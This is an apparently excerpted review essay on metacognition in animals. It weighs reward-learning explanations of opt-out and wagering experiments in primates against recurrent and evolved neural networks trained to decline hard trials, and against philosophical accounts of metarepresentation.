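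The monkey bets after it has answered, so it can't be choosing the bet simply because the possible answers are weaker. Values for particular densities or line lengths are also useless in a memory task. Crystal and Foote suggest that the animal carries over a flat strength for the safe option, but this would work only if the strengths of answers in the two tasks were on a common scale. Experimenters usually train the primary task before they add the bets, so food could provide that scale. But the animal would also have to remember how strong its answer was until it placed the bet.

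Response time is a simpler cue. Animals tend to respond more slowly when they are unsure. Suppose a monkey is right 75% of the time. Its correct answers take 1 second on average and its errors take 1.5 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The best rule is to bet high after any answer that took less than about 1.3 seconds. A monkey that followed this rule would bet high after 86% of its correct answers and 28% of its errors.

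The rule would also transfer immediately. If every answer in the memory task took half a second longer, the monkey would bet high after 28% of its correct answers and 1% of its errors. It would bet high far too rarely but would still pass the usual test, which only compares bets after correct and incorrect answers. An experimenter could distinguish this rule from a more direct use of memory by changing how long the animal takes to respond without changing its accuracy.

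Some evidence counts against response time as the main cue. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that Cai and colleagues' monkeys relied on it only when the researchers had disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. With that region working normally, the monkeys must have used something else. This is good evidence about those monkeys, but it doesn't show what other monkeys used in their first trials on a new task.

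Visible hesitation could work the same way. The review also describes three chimpanzees whose hands wavered more between pictures on a touchscreen as the task got harder. The chimpanzees had no opt-out response, so the experiment shows that the cue was available but not that they used it. Researchers call such a cue public because an outside observer can see it too. Only the animal can detect a private cue, such as the strength of its own memory.

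In *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, Brown tried to limit the public cues. In the last of six experiments, the monkeys chose, before a memory test appeared, whether to take it, and their choices still varied with its difficulty. She calls her results provisional evidence for a private cue that works across different tasks. That cue could be uncertainty, as she suggests, or the strength of the answer the animal is about to give. Either would let a reward learner transfer its choices without new training.

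The replies based on response time and on a flat strength carried between tasks both appear to be only suggestions so far. Ferrigno and colleagues credit Le Pelley with proposing an associative explanation of betting, in which the animal learns which patterns of response earn the most reward. Any such model needs an input that is still available when the animal bets.

### Competition between responses

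In the 2008 simulations, the model opts out whenever no answer is strong. Researchers call this response competition, because the opt-out competes with the answers. Experimenters can reduce the competition by having the animal make its decision before the test or after it answers.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes two experiments in which orangutans and gorillas could either try to remember which cup hid two grapes or take one guaranteed grape. They tended to take the guaranteed grape when they lacked the information they needed. But when they had to choose before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment still avoided the tests. Response competition or associative learning may therefore explain the other apes' earlier success.

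Chimpanzees did better when the decision came after the answer. They answered a question on a computer and then, before any feedback, had to walk to the place where food would appear if they were right. They set off more often after correct answers than after errors. Capuchins also passed a similar test, though less precisely. A strong answer could make an animal more likely to move by raising its expectation of food, but this explanation again requires the strength of the answer to persist after the animal has given it.

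In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton showed six rhesus monkeys five pictures, one after another, drawn from a set of 6,000. The monkeys were then tested on which of two of those pictures had come first. Both pictures were on the screen while the monkey decided whether to take the test, but they did not respond to touch until it accepted. The monkeys declined more often when the two pictures had appeared close together in the list, which was also when they made more errors. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

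The design prevents a quick touch on a picture from cutting off the chance to decline. The pictures can still compete with the option to decline before the monkey moves, because a monkey that can see both pictures may already be drawn to one of them. Hiding the test until the monkey had chosen whether to take it would be a stricter control.

Templer and colleagues also looked at response times. The monkeys took 1,565 milliseconds on average to decline and 1,367 to accept, but these times did not vary reliably with how far apart the pictures had been. They conclude that response time could not have controlled the decision. That is reasonable as an account of why the monkeys declined hard tests more often than easy ones, but less so for choices between tests of the same difficulty, where slower responses might still have led them to decline.

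The paper's explanation of the slower declines also resembles a simple rule about time. The paper suggests that the monkey searches its memory, accepts as soon as it finds the information, and declines after a slightly longer search that finds nothing. A learner could discover from its rewards that it does better to accept when something comes to mind quickly and decline when nothing does.

### Looking before choosing

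Researchers have also tested response competition with tasks in which an animal can look for missing information instead of opting out. An experimenter puts food in one of several tubes, and the animal can bend down and look inside before choosing. Apes and macaques look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. If they looked only because no tube attracted them strongly, better food should make them choose sooner and look less. Neither apes nor macaques showed this pattern in experiments, and apes looked more than necessary when the food was better.

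An expected-payoff learner could produce that result. Looking is worthwhile when its benefit exceeds its cost, which means

(1 − p) × r > k

where p is the chance of choosing correctly without looking, r is the value of the food and k is the cost of looking. If k is 0.2 and r is 1, the animal should look whenever p is below 0.8. If r rises to 2, it should look whenever p is below 0.9. Better food therefore makes looking worthwhile even when the animal is fairly sure, so the result counts against response competition but not against reward learning in general.

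Results from animals outside the laboratory are more mixed. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, some monkeys looked less when looking was costly, and others looked more when the food was better, but only one monkey did both. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* extends the work to rats. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* raises the concern that most of these tasks offer only one way to search, so an animal could learn a routine of looking whenever it has not seen the food go in, without working out what it needs to know.

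### The delay, or the memory itself

In memory tasks, an animal could opt out because of the delay alone, as Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest pigeons do. Hampton's trials without a sample picture had already counted against this explanation for his monkeys.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes a 2010 experiment in which Washburn and colleagues impaired a monkey's memory directly. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil near the head produces brief magnetic pulses that disturb activity in the brain beneath it. The monkey still used the opt-out response appropriately. According to the review, this rules out external cues, because the stimulation changed the monkey's memory and not the test.

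The stimulation result comes from one monkey, and the stimulation can act as a cue because the coil clicks and the pulses can be felt. The monkey might learn that it usually fails tests that follow a pulse. The right control is an equally noticeable pulse that leaves memory intact. Even with perfect controls, though, the result would be consistent with the response-strength account of memory that Crystal and Foote sketched but did not fit to data. On that account, a pulse that weakens the memory also weakens the tendency to answer, so declining becomes the stronger response.

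Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014) examined the alternatives together in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*. According to the 2024 review, they ruled out six explanations other than memory monitoring, and their results support the idea that monkeys use memory strength as a discriminative cue, which is a signal that an animal learns to act on, such as a light that shows when to press a lever.

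This strongly supports a private cue and makes explanations based only on the delay or the test display unlikely for these monkeys. It does not exclude reward learning, because a reward learner can learn how to respond to a private cue. The remaining explanation is a reward learner that perceives the strength of its own memory and uses it as the cue.

In other experiments, researchers temporarily shut down particular regions of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys did just as well on a memory test but became worse at judging their memory afterward. This is hard to explain with a model in which the same competition between answers settles both the answer and the bet. But a learner could show this pattern if it stored the values of its bets separately from the values of its answers, since damage to one store could spare the other.

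### Middle responses and memory loads

Associative accounts often treat opting out as a third answer, which the animal gives to intermediate stimuli. If opting out worked in the same way as a rewarded "middle" response, animals should have learned both about equally well. Beran, Smith and colleagues tested this with six capuchins in *The psychological organization of "uncertainty" responses and "middle" responses*. The capuchins readily made the "middle" response but hardly used the opt-out.

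But only the middle response earned food, and a later experiment by Beran's team suggests that payoffs matter to capuchins. When the researchers changed the rewards, capuchins opted out more on trials where they were less likely to succeed, though still fairly rarely. Capuchins also tolerate risk well, which would make them more willing to guess. The original result therefore rules out treating every opt-out as an ordinary category response, but it doesn't rule out the idea that the animal compares payoffs.

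*Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (Smith, Coutinho and colleagues, 2013) compared opting out with classifying by adding a second task. Four macaques judged the density of boxes, and on some trials they had to do a memory task at the same time. The memory task disrupted their opt-outs far more than their sparse, middle or dense responses. This suggests that opting out draws more heavily on working memory and attention than classifying a box does.

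A weaker opt-out strength could explain this. In the 2008 simulation of the rats' task, halving only that strength would reduce opt-outs at the boundary between "short" and "long" from about 51% to 24%, without moving the boundary. Noisier percepts would not explain this well, because they should disturb the sparse, middle and dense responses too.

A modeler must explain why a memory task would weaken only the opt-out strength. Perhaps the animal's tendency to make an unrewarded response is weaker and easier to disrupt. Researchers could test this by rewarding the opt-out and middle responses equally and repeating the memory task. No one appears to have simulated this explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the fixed-strength model than most of the others, even though a modeler could adjust the model to fit it.

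Carruthers's account, in which a monkey opts out if it feels bad when it imagines answering, could also explain the result. The memory task would interfere with imagining the actions, but the monkey could still give a practiced answer such as "sparse" without imagining anything.

### Changing the stakes

A monkey that always opts out of the same densities might just have a habit. *Cashing Out* (Zakrzewski, Perdue et al., 2014) addressed the criticism that opting out is associative by testing how flexibly rhesus macaques and people use the response. The useful test for a model is to change the stakes while keeping the stimuli the same.

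In a simple example task, a correct answer earns one pellet, opting out earns nothing, and the penalty for an error varies from trial to trial. The best choices for an observer with the same perceptual noise as the earlier sparse-dense monkey are as follows.

| Pellets lost after an error | Chance of being correct needed to answer | Opts out if the box looks this close to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
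| 1 | 50% | never |
| 3 | 75% | within 4.7 steps |
| 9 | 90% | within 9.0 steps |

If a box looks six steps from the boundary, the better answer has about an 80% chance of being correct. The observer should therefore answer when it could lose three pellets and opt out when it could lose nine. A learner with a single value for that percept would make the same choice regardless of the stakes.

A reward-learning model could explain choices that change with the stakes if it treated the stakes as a second input and learned a value for each combination of percept and stakes. Jozefowiez and colleagues made the same change when they added the delay. Their payoff formula extends easily to changing stakes, but no one appears to have fitted it to the macaques' choices in *Cashing Out*.

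A stronger test would introduce an amount the animal has never had at stake. A learner that stores only average payoffs would have to generalize from familiar amounts. That might work for an amount between two familiar ones, but it should work less well for one much larger than any of them.

### An illusion that costs tokens

Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon (2017) looked for errors in monkeys' confidence rather than successes. People who study a list of words expect to remember the ones in large print better, although they don't. To look for a similar illusion in monkeys, the researchers showed them a drawing and then had them find it among four. The monkeys bet on their answers either before or after giving them.

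The monkeys had trained on dark gray drawings. In the experiment, half the trials used black drawings and half used light gray ones, all on a white background. The monkeys made more high bets on the black drawings, though they were no more accurate with them. The effect was small, but it remained when the researchers took accuracy into account.

Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) call this result strong evidence that the monkeys' bets are not just associative learning. They argue that contrast did not predict the monkeys' accuracy, so the monkeys lost tokens by using it to bet, whereas an associative learner should maximize its reward.

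That argument works against a perfect reward maximizer, but a learner still in training makes mistakes, and generalization can cause them. The 2019 paper reports that the monkeys bet more on complex drawings and on ones that looked unlike the rest, and that they were also more accurate with those drawings. Betting high on drawings that stand out was therefore usually rewarded, and a learner could have extended that habit to black drawings, which stand out for another reason.

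The mistake may also have lost the monkeys too few tokens for them to correct it quickly. If a monkey is right 70% of the time, a high bet wins 1.2 tokens on average and a low bet wins 1. Switching to a low bet because a drawing is pale then loses the monkey an average of only 0.2 tokens a trial, which is hard to detect when each high bet wins or loses three. If the monkeys were generalizing, the effect of contrast should fade with enough training. No one appears to have modeled this explanation.

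The illusion is still evidence against the idea that monkeys bet only by reading the strength of their memories directly. It suggests that they also use features of the drawing, as people use the size of print. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that this does not show that monkeys lack direct access to their memories, since people use such shortcuts and also think about their own thoughts.

### What a map from percepts to values cannot do

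A learner that only maps the current percept to a value can produce several of these results. It can opt out on the first trial of a new problem if the opt-out symbol has kept some value. If its percept is a memory trace, it can opt out when magnetic pulses weaken that trace. It can also prefer a rewarded middle response to an unrewarded opt-out, and bet too much on high-contrast drawings. It cannot produce the results below.

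| Result | Smallest addition | How far researchers have taken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bets track accuracy after the animal has answered | A memory of the percept or of the answer's strength | Le Pelley proposed an associative explanation of betting |
| Bets transfer from perception to memory | An internal or behavioral cue that both tasks share, such as answer strength or response time | Suggested |
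| Opt-outs rise with the delay, and accuracy is higher on chosen trials | The delay as a second input | Jozefowiez and colleagues simulated it |
| The same percept leads to different choices at different stakes | The stakes as a second input | The payoff formula covers it, without a published fit |
| A memory task disrupts opting out more than answering | An opt-out strength that depends on the memory load, or a decision step that uses working memory | Suggested |

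The delay and the stakes are features of the task that an experimenter can present or withhold, but answer strength comes from the animal's own processing and can be used the same way in a density task as in a memory task. A learner that kept this strength available could bet after answering and transfer its bets to a new task without learning new values. The model would still need a further change to account for why a memory task disrupts the animal's opt-outs so much more than its answers.

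## Neural networks trained by reward to opt out

In the learning models above, the modeler chose what the learner could detect and store. In a recurrent neural network, training determines much of this. The network's units feed their activity back into it from one moment to the next, so it can retain earlier inputs or the strength of an answer it has not yet given.

A few teams have trained or evolved networks on tasks with an opt-out response, using only reward. Like monkeys, the networks opt out more on harder trials and are more accurate on trials they choose to answer than on trials they are forced to answer. But no one appears to have tested a single network on the full set of animal tests. Claims about how the networks would respond to delayed feedback, changed stakes and new tasks are mainly predictions based on how they learn.

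### A motion task with a sure option

*Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) uses a task that Kiani and Shadlen had given to monkeys. The monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The dots vanish, and after a delay the monkey looks toward one of two targets to report the direction. On a random half of the trials, a third target appears during the delay. Choosing it earns a smaller but certain reward.

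The network received noisy evidence for left and for right every 10 milliseconds, instead of dots. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and the sure option earned 0.7. By the earlier formula, the network should answer when it has more than a 70% chance of being correct. The sure option appeared only after the evidence had stopped, and nothing earlier in the trial showed whether it would appear. The network therefore had to judge the direction on every trial and keep that judgment through part of the delay.

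The trained network took the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When it declined the sure option, it was more accurate than on trials with motion of the same strength and duration but no sure option. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the network, like the monkeys, relied on an internal sense of uncertainty and not only on stimulus difficulty. The comparison rules out difficulty alone, but, as with the simulated rats, opting out whenever the evidence on a trial is weak would give the same result.

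The network's activity fits this simpler description. One unit shown in the paper fired more before one answer than before the other, and at an intermediate rate when the network took the sure option. Response competition predicts this, because the network would opt out when neither answer had built up much support.

The finding is which trials the network chose to opt out of. Its overall opt-out rate is not a finding, because the team trained it to reach a certain accuracy while taking the sure option 40–50% of the time.

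A network can also learn this pattern without being trained to maximize reward. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network that learned to predict sequences of events and chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief.

### How a policy gradient works

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the motion network, the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the policy. During training, the network picks its actions at random according to these probabilities. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes the weights so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely:

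change in weights = learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

The rule is easier to follow for one percept and two options. Let P be the probability of answering, and let h be the log-odds of answering, ln(P / (1 − P)). With a learning rate α and an expected reward b, the updates are

after answering: h ← h + α × (1 − P) × (reward − b)

after opting out: h ← h − α × P × (reward − b)

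Suppose the network would be right 60% of the time on this percept, P is 0.5, α is 0.1 and b is 0.6. A correct answer raises h by 0.02 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.03, so over many answers the changes cancel out. Taking the sure 0.7 lowers h by 0.005 each time, so the network drifts toward opting out. In general,

average change in h = α × P × (1 − P) × (average reward for answering − reward for opting out)

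The network therefore moves toward answering a percept whenever answering earns more than opting out. No one has to label any trial as uncertain.

The expected reward b does not affect the average update, but a good estimate of it makes individual updates less noisy. Song's team trained a second network, the value network, to estimate b from the first network's activity. Without the value network, learning sometimes still worked but was much less reliable. The value network predicted more reward when the motion was strong in either direction, so its output served as a measure of confidence.

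The motion network doesn't need that measure to opt out, because its decision network makes choices without the value network. The team compares the value network to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where inactivation disrupts reports of confidence but not the accuracy of decisions. But switching off the value network after training would leave the motion network's sure-option choices unchanged, which is a problem for the comparison.

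### Why the network's activity reflects its chance of being right

Computer scientists call a task partially observable when the learner's inputs don't fully reveal the state of the world. Here, the direction of the motion is hidden, and each input is only a noisy clue to it. The best action depends on everything the learner has observed so far. A belief state summarizes those observations as a probability for each possible state of the world.

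Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, worked out the belief state for the monkeys' motion task. Their observer starts with a bell curve of possible motion strengths, centered on zero with standard deviation σ0. Positive strengths mean rightward motion and negative ones mean leftward. The observer then receives samples of the motion, each with noise of standard deviation σz. If t samples add up to Z, the probability that the motion is rightward is

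Φ((Z / σz²) / √(t / σz² + 1 / σ0²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, as before. Suppose σz is 1 and σ0 is 0.2. If 11 samples add up to 5, the probability is about 80%. If it takes 75 samples to reach the same total, the probability is only 69%, because a long run of noise could easily add up to that much. With a sure option worth 0.7, the observer should answer after the 11 samples but opt out after the 75.

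One belief state thus provides both the better answer and the probability that it is correct. Khalvati and colleagues report that their model explains two monkeys' accuracy and predicts when they chose the sure option.

A recurrent network doesn't start with this formula, but training by reward favors activity that differs between good and poor evidence, because the network needs that difference to opt out on the right trials. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) measured this effect in networks learning the values of actions. As the networks learned, their activity carried more information about the beliefs that mattered for reward and less about the others. This supports the general mechanism, although the study wasn't about opting out.

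In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) studied what a network needs to combine evidence over time. They used reward to train agents on images of moving dots. They calculated that an agent using only a single moment of motion could be right at most 80.3% of the time. Recurrent agents passed that limit after roughly a million steps of experience, but agents trained only on noiseless motion did not, on average. Agents without recurrent connections seemed to respond to a single extreme sample instead of adding up the evidence.

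None of these agents could opt out. If they could, those without recurrent connections might still opt out on hard trials, when no extreme sample appeared. But they should be worse at identifying the trials they would get wrong, because they ignore most of the evidence.

### Networks that evolved to decline memory tests

*Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (Yamato, Suzuki and Arita, 2022) used simulated evolution instead of a policy gradient. Its task followed Hampton's memory experiment with monkeys. A network received one of five patterns, followed by a delay filled with blank patterns. It then had to take a test in which it picked out the original pattern, except that on two-thirds of trials it could decline the test. A correct choice earned 1, a wrong one 0, and declining 0.3.

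The team ran evolution ten times, with 300 networks in each generation. Each network performed 300 trials, and the best scorer in each group of five became the parent of the next five. After 1,000 generations, the team analyzed a network from one of the runs in detail.

That network declined more often as the delay grew. After a delay of 40 steps, it gave these results, averaged over the five patterns:

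| Type of test | Share of tests when it had a choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 26% | 81% |
| Declined, if it had answered anyway | 74% | 20% |
| Forced | – | 35% |

Researchers can't see how an animal would have done on a test it declined, but they could with this network. It would have done no better than chance on those tests, which is 20% with five patterns. Accuracy across chosen and declined tests together was about 36%, almost the same as on forced tests, so the network's whole advantage on chosen tests came from which ones it took.

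The chosen-forced advantage is about 46 percentage points, compared with six in the models of the rats. Those models used bell-curve noise, so they would have answered many of the declined trials correctly. The network's memory after a long delay was closer to all or nothing. A large advantage in an animal might therefore reflect this kind of memory, and is not necessarily evidence against a reward-based explanation.

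The delay alone could not explain the network's choices. On ordinary trials with this delay, taking every test would earn 0.35 on average and declining every test would earn 0.30. The network earned about 0.43 by taking some tests and declining others, because its choices depended on whether the memory was still there.

The simulated evolution directly rewarded networks for declining when they had no memory. In 50 of the 300 trials, the network saw no pattern to remember, and declining earned the full reward of 1. Hampton's experiment used trials without a sample as a control and did not encourage declining in this way.

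The evolved network stores the pattern in the weights of connections to one particular neuron. When the network has to choose, a constant input passes through those connections. If the pattern has been lost, the neuron receives a negative total input and changes other connections so that the network declines. Yamato and colleagues argue that the changed connections represent the state of the memory, but they found such a network in only one of their ten runs. They also sketch a simpler network that would decline on the same basis without forming such a representation, so opt-out behavior would not distinguish the two.

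### A bias that networks share with animals

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained deep networks without recurrent connections to judge whether a striped patch tilted left or right. The networks learned from reward and could opt out of the judgment for a smaller, guaranteed reward. The team tested 100 of them on images with high contrast and a lot of visual noise, and on images with low contrast and little noise. The networks were equally accurate on both kinds of image, but they opted out less often on the high-contrast ones, as animals do in similar experiments.

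The team attributes the bias to training, where high contrast usually made an image easier to judge. It tested this explanation on networks that learned from labeled digits and gave confidence ratings instead of opting out. The bias disappeared when contrast and noise always rose together in training, reversed when only noise varied, and was about five times as large when only contrast varied.

Ferrigno and colleagues found that their monkeys lost tokens by betting more on high-contrast drawings, and argued that an associative learner should not do this. The networks show that a learner trained only by reward can make the same kind of mistake by relying on a cue that was useful during training. No one appears to have trained a network on the monkeys' own task, so this result supports the generalization explanation but does not test it directly.

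The networks also needed protection from a problem described earlier, in which a learner opts out so often that it never finds out how good its answers could be. An untrained network guesses between left and right, so even on easy trials, answering earns only 0.5 on average, less than a sure reward of 0.7. A policy gradient makes this problem worse because its average change is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of answering. When P falls to 1%, the network learns to answer only about 4% as fast as when P is 50%.

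Webb and colleagues avoided this by starting the reward for opting out at 0.5 and raising it with the network's accuracy, up to 0.75. The evolved networks could not decline tests during their first 100 generations. In the motion task, half the trials had no sure option, so the network continued to practice answering. Animal trainers similarly teach the primary task before adding the opt-out.

Damage affects the networks differently than it affects animals. Shutting down parts of a monkey's frontal cortex can make the monkey worse at judging its memory without impairing the memory itself. Webb and colleagues damaged the last hidden layer of their model to look for a similar effect, but did not find one. Units involved in decisions and units involved in confidence were mixed together in that layer.

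A model with a separate component for confidence can lose the ability to judge its own answers without becoming less accurate. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed such a component, which they call a self-model, from an artificial agent. The agent's accuracy on the task did not suffer, but its confidence no longer distinguished correct answers from errors. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than an error fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance level. The researchers calculated how useful the confidence would be for betting, but the agent did not place bets. The result shows that a separate component is enough to produce the effect, but not that training by reward would create one.

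### Learning from a block's total reward

In the monkey experiments with delayed feedback, the animals learned how they had done only at the end of a block. The evolved memory networks never received a reward signal, and a network's total score over 300 trials affected only whether it had offspring. They still came to decline the right tests, but each run of evolution used about 90 million trials, far more than any monkey could complete.

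A policy gradient can also learn from a block's total reward, using it in place of each trial's own reward and the average total as the expected reward. Each total includes rewards from other trials, but if the trials are independent, those rewards are the same on average whether the network answered a given trial or opted out. Their effects cancel out over many blocks, leaving the same average change as immediate feedback would produce. The order in which food and time-outs arrive makes no difference because the algorithm uses only the total.

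With delayed feedback, the simple learner described earlier learned almost equal values for answering easy and hard percepts. But a policy gradient keeps changing the probability of answering as long as one option yields more reward, so a small difference in reward can eventually produce a strong preference.

The drawback is noise. Suppose the trials are an even mix of the 95% and 60% percepts from the earlier example, with the same payoffs, and the network starts by answering a random half of them. The table shows roughly how many trials the network would need before the combined push toward declining the hard percepts is twice its typical chance variation. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the network's choices don't change in the meantime.

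| When feedback arrives | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| After every trial | 170 |
| After every 20 trials | 2,300 |
| After every 100 trials | 12,000 |

In both delayed conditions, the network needs nearly 120 blocks. It therefore learns slightly less about the hard percepts from a whole block than from a single hard trial with immediate feedback. Delayed feedback slows reward learning but does not prevent it. An experimenter could look for this kind of learning by varying block length, because such a learner should need proportionally more trials when blocks are longer.

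The learner also needs a record of what it perceived and did on every trial in the block. Song and colleagues get this record within a trial by tracing the network's activity backward through time, which they acknowledge is not biologically plausible. Miconi (2015), in *Training recurrent neural networks with sparse, delayed rewards for flexible decision tasks*, used a more realistic rule that adjusts each connection using the activity on both sides of it and the reward that follows. His networks learned a memory task from reward delivered only at the end of each trial. He too had to subtract the expected reward, as the commentary *Neural networks subtract and conquer* notes. Keeping a record through one trial is much easier than keeping it through a block, so his result doesn't show that a brain could learn from block totals.

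Learning from block totals also does not explain the monkey that put the boundary between sparse and dense at level 16 instead of 21. Moving the boundary would have earned him more food, so a monkey learning this way should eventually have moved it. He might have completed too few blocks to learn this, but a modeler would then have to show that the same number was enough for him to learn where to opt out.

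### Changing the stakes

In the belief-state model, the observer opts out when its chance of being correct falls below the value of the sure reward divided by the value of the reward for a correct answer. If the sure reward rises from 0.7 to 0.85 times the reward for a correct answer, the model predicts that an observer with an 80% chance of being correct will immediately switch from answering to opting out.

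A network trained with a single set of payoffs cannot do this. Its weights reflect the old threshold of 0.7, so it would keep answering until further training changed them. Further training should work, because reward amounts shape what these networks learn. Song and colleagues trained networks to choose between amounts of two kinds of juice, A and B. When the rewards made one unit of A worth 2.2 units of B, the trained network's choices implied a ratio of 2.0, and when they made it worth 4.1, the choices implied 4.0. Engineers use the same principle with language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), for example, treats the reward for abstaining as a setting that controls how often a model abstains.

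To adjust without retraining, the network needs information about the current stakes. An experimenter could provide the stakes as an input and vary them during training, as with the reward learners discussed earlier.

The network could also infer the stakes from recent rewards if its activity carried over from one trial to the next. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* describes networks that did something similar. They chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities switched at an unpredictable point near the middle of a block of trials. The networks' choices were consistent with those of monkeys on a similar task. This suggests that a network could also track changes in the value of opting out, but no one appears to have tested this.

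### The first trial of a new task

Monkeys that learned to bet on perceptual judgments later bet sensibly in a memory task. No one appears to have tested a reward-trained network for this kind of transfer. A network trained only on density might well fail, because its opt-out could depend on units that respond only to density.

Training on many tasks should make transfer more likely. Suppose researchers train one network to judge density, pitch and duration, with the same opt-out response and payoffs in each task. The network could learn a separate rule for each task. But if the tasks share units that encode the strength of the leading answer, opting out when that strength is low earns reward in all of them. Every task then strengthens the same connection from those units to the opt-out response, while only density trials strengthen a rule about density. A small network would be more likely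 to use the shared rule, since it has less capacity for separate ones.

The networks that judged digits and tilted patches suggest that a suitable signal can develop. Webb and colleagues found that two dimensions accounted for almost all the variation in activity in the last hidden layer. One tracked which of the two answers the network favored, and the other tracked confidence, which closely followed how strongly it favored either answer. If a new task used the same dimensions, the network could opt out sensibly on the first trial.

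The network might still opt out too often or too rarely. Suppose the new task produces answers twice as strong as in the old tasks for the same accuracy. The network would then answer many trials it should decline, but would still opt out most on the hardest ones. Like the response-time rule for bets, it would pass the usual test for transfer, so it is also worth checking whether its threshold suits the payoffs.

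New problems of the kind Harlow used require a different sort of transfer, because the network has to learn the correct item within each problem. A recurrent network can do this without changing its weights if its inputs include the outcome of the last trial. Whether it should opt out on the first trial depends on whether opting out reveals the correct item. Suppose a problem lasts six trials, a correct answer earns 1 and opting out earns 0.7. A network that guesses on the first trial and then uses the outcome earns 5.5 on average. If it opts out once and guesses on the second trial, it earns 5.2 on average, because it learns which item is correct one trial later. If opting out revealed the correct item, opting out on the first trial would earn 5.7 and be better than guessing.

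To test transfer directly, researchers could train a network on all but one of a set of tasks, fix its weights, and then present the remaining task with the opt-out available from the start and no feedback. If the network opted out mainly on hard trials, its reward history on the other tasks would be enough to explain the transfer. Researchers could also vary the number of training tasks. If transfer appeared only after training on many tasks, a monkey's experience in earlier experiments would matter a great deal in interpreting its first trials on a new task.

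## Whether a learned value of answering is about the agent's own state

A reward learner can opt out of hard trials using only stored values and a rule for comparing them. Whether this involves metarepresentation depends on what those values represent. The learned value of answering, given a particular percept, might be about the box on the screen, the food that answering will bring, or how reliably the animal judges boxes.

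### What changes the value

Suppose sparse and dense boxes are equally common, and "dense" is the right answer for 80% of the boxes that look a certain way to an animal. A correct answer earns 1 and an error loses 3, so the value of answering is 0.2. The table shows the value after each of three separate changes, once the animal has relearned it. The box looks the same in every row.

| What changes | Chance that "dense" is right | Value of answering |
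|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.2 |
| A correct answer earns 2 | 80% | 1.0 |
| Dense boxes become three times as common as sparse ones | 92% | 0.69 |
| The animal's eyesight gets worse | 70% | −0.2 |

The learned value of answering changes while the apparent density stays the same, so it can't be only about density. It also rises with the reward, which means it can't be only about reliability. Even the chance of being right depends only partly on the animal, since it rises when dense boxes become more common.

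In every row, the value equals the average payoff for answering, which the animal has to compare with the payoff for opting out. Expected reward is therefore the best candidate for what the value represents.

However, "reward" could mean either the food or the internal signal that food produces, and a prediction of that signal would be about the agent itself in a weak sense. De Font Reaulx argues against confusing a reward signal with its target, because the signal provides information about value but does not constitute it. On that view, the learned value is about how good the outcome will be.

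### Carrying information and representing it

If the payoffs never change, anyone who knows them can work out the animal's accuracy from the value of answering:

p = (V + c) / (r + c)

With r = 1 and c = 3, a value of 0.2 corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. The value therefore carries information about the animal's reliability, but carrying that information may not be enough for the value to represent reliability.

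*Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) explains the difference with neurons that respond to the length of a line. The group's average firing rate represents the length. The spread of firing rates shows how closely the neurons agree, so it carries information about how reliable the percept is. If the brain also uses the spread to decide how much influence the percept should have, the spread becomes a metacognitive representation, and the paper calls this use metacognition.

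Their glossary classifies the value of a stimulus as an object-level representation, meaning one that isn't about a cognitive process. A learned value of answering would seem to be one too. But a reward learner would count as metacognitive if it took the spread of its own neurons as an input and learned to opt out when the spread was wide. They call this system 1 metacognition, which works automatically and uses little working memory. They think many animals have it and that simple reinforcement learning could produce it. So in their view, evidence that an animal opts out because of reward learning is not evidence against metacognition.

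The weak point is that a single quantity can play both roles. The account's possible sources of confidence include the same evidence that the decision uses, which in a density task could be the distance between the percept and the boundary. It is odd to say that this distance is about the box when the animal uses it to answer "dense" but about the animal's reliability when the animal uses it to opt out. The account needs a further condition, perhaps that the animal responds in the same way to low reliability from different causes.

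### Errors about expectations

In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a different part of a reward learner, the prediction error that corrects the learned value, is metarepresentational, meaning that it is about another representation.

*Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about Shea's paper, explains his test. A signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. For example, a price tag is a representation, and a remark that its price is lower than last week's is about its content, while a remark that it came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content.

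In an earlier example, an animal expected 0.1 and lost 3, so the prediction error was −3.1. On Shea's view, that signal is correct only if the stored expectation was 3.1 higher than the outcome, and it also works as an instruction to lower the expectation. The animal doesn't need a concept of expectation for the signal to play either role.

Shea's claim is about real brains, where neuroscientists have found such a signal. The blog post describes recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997. The neurons fired in a burst when a reward came without warning. When a familiar cue came before the reward, they fired at the cue instead of the reward. If the reward then did not come, their firing dropped when it was due.

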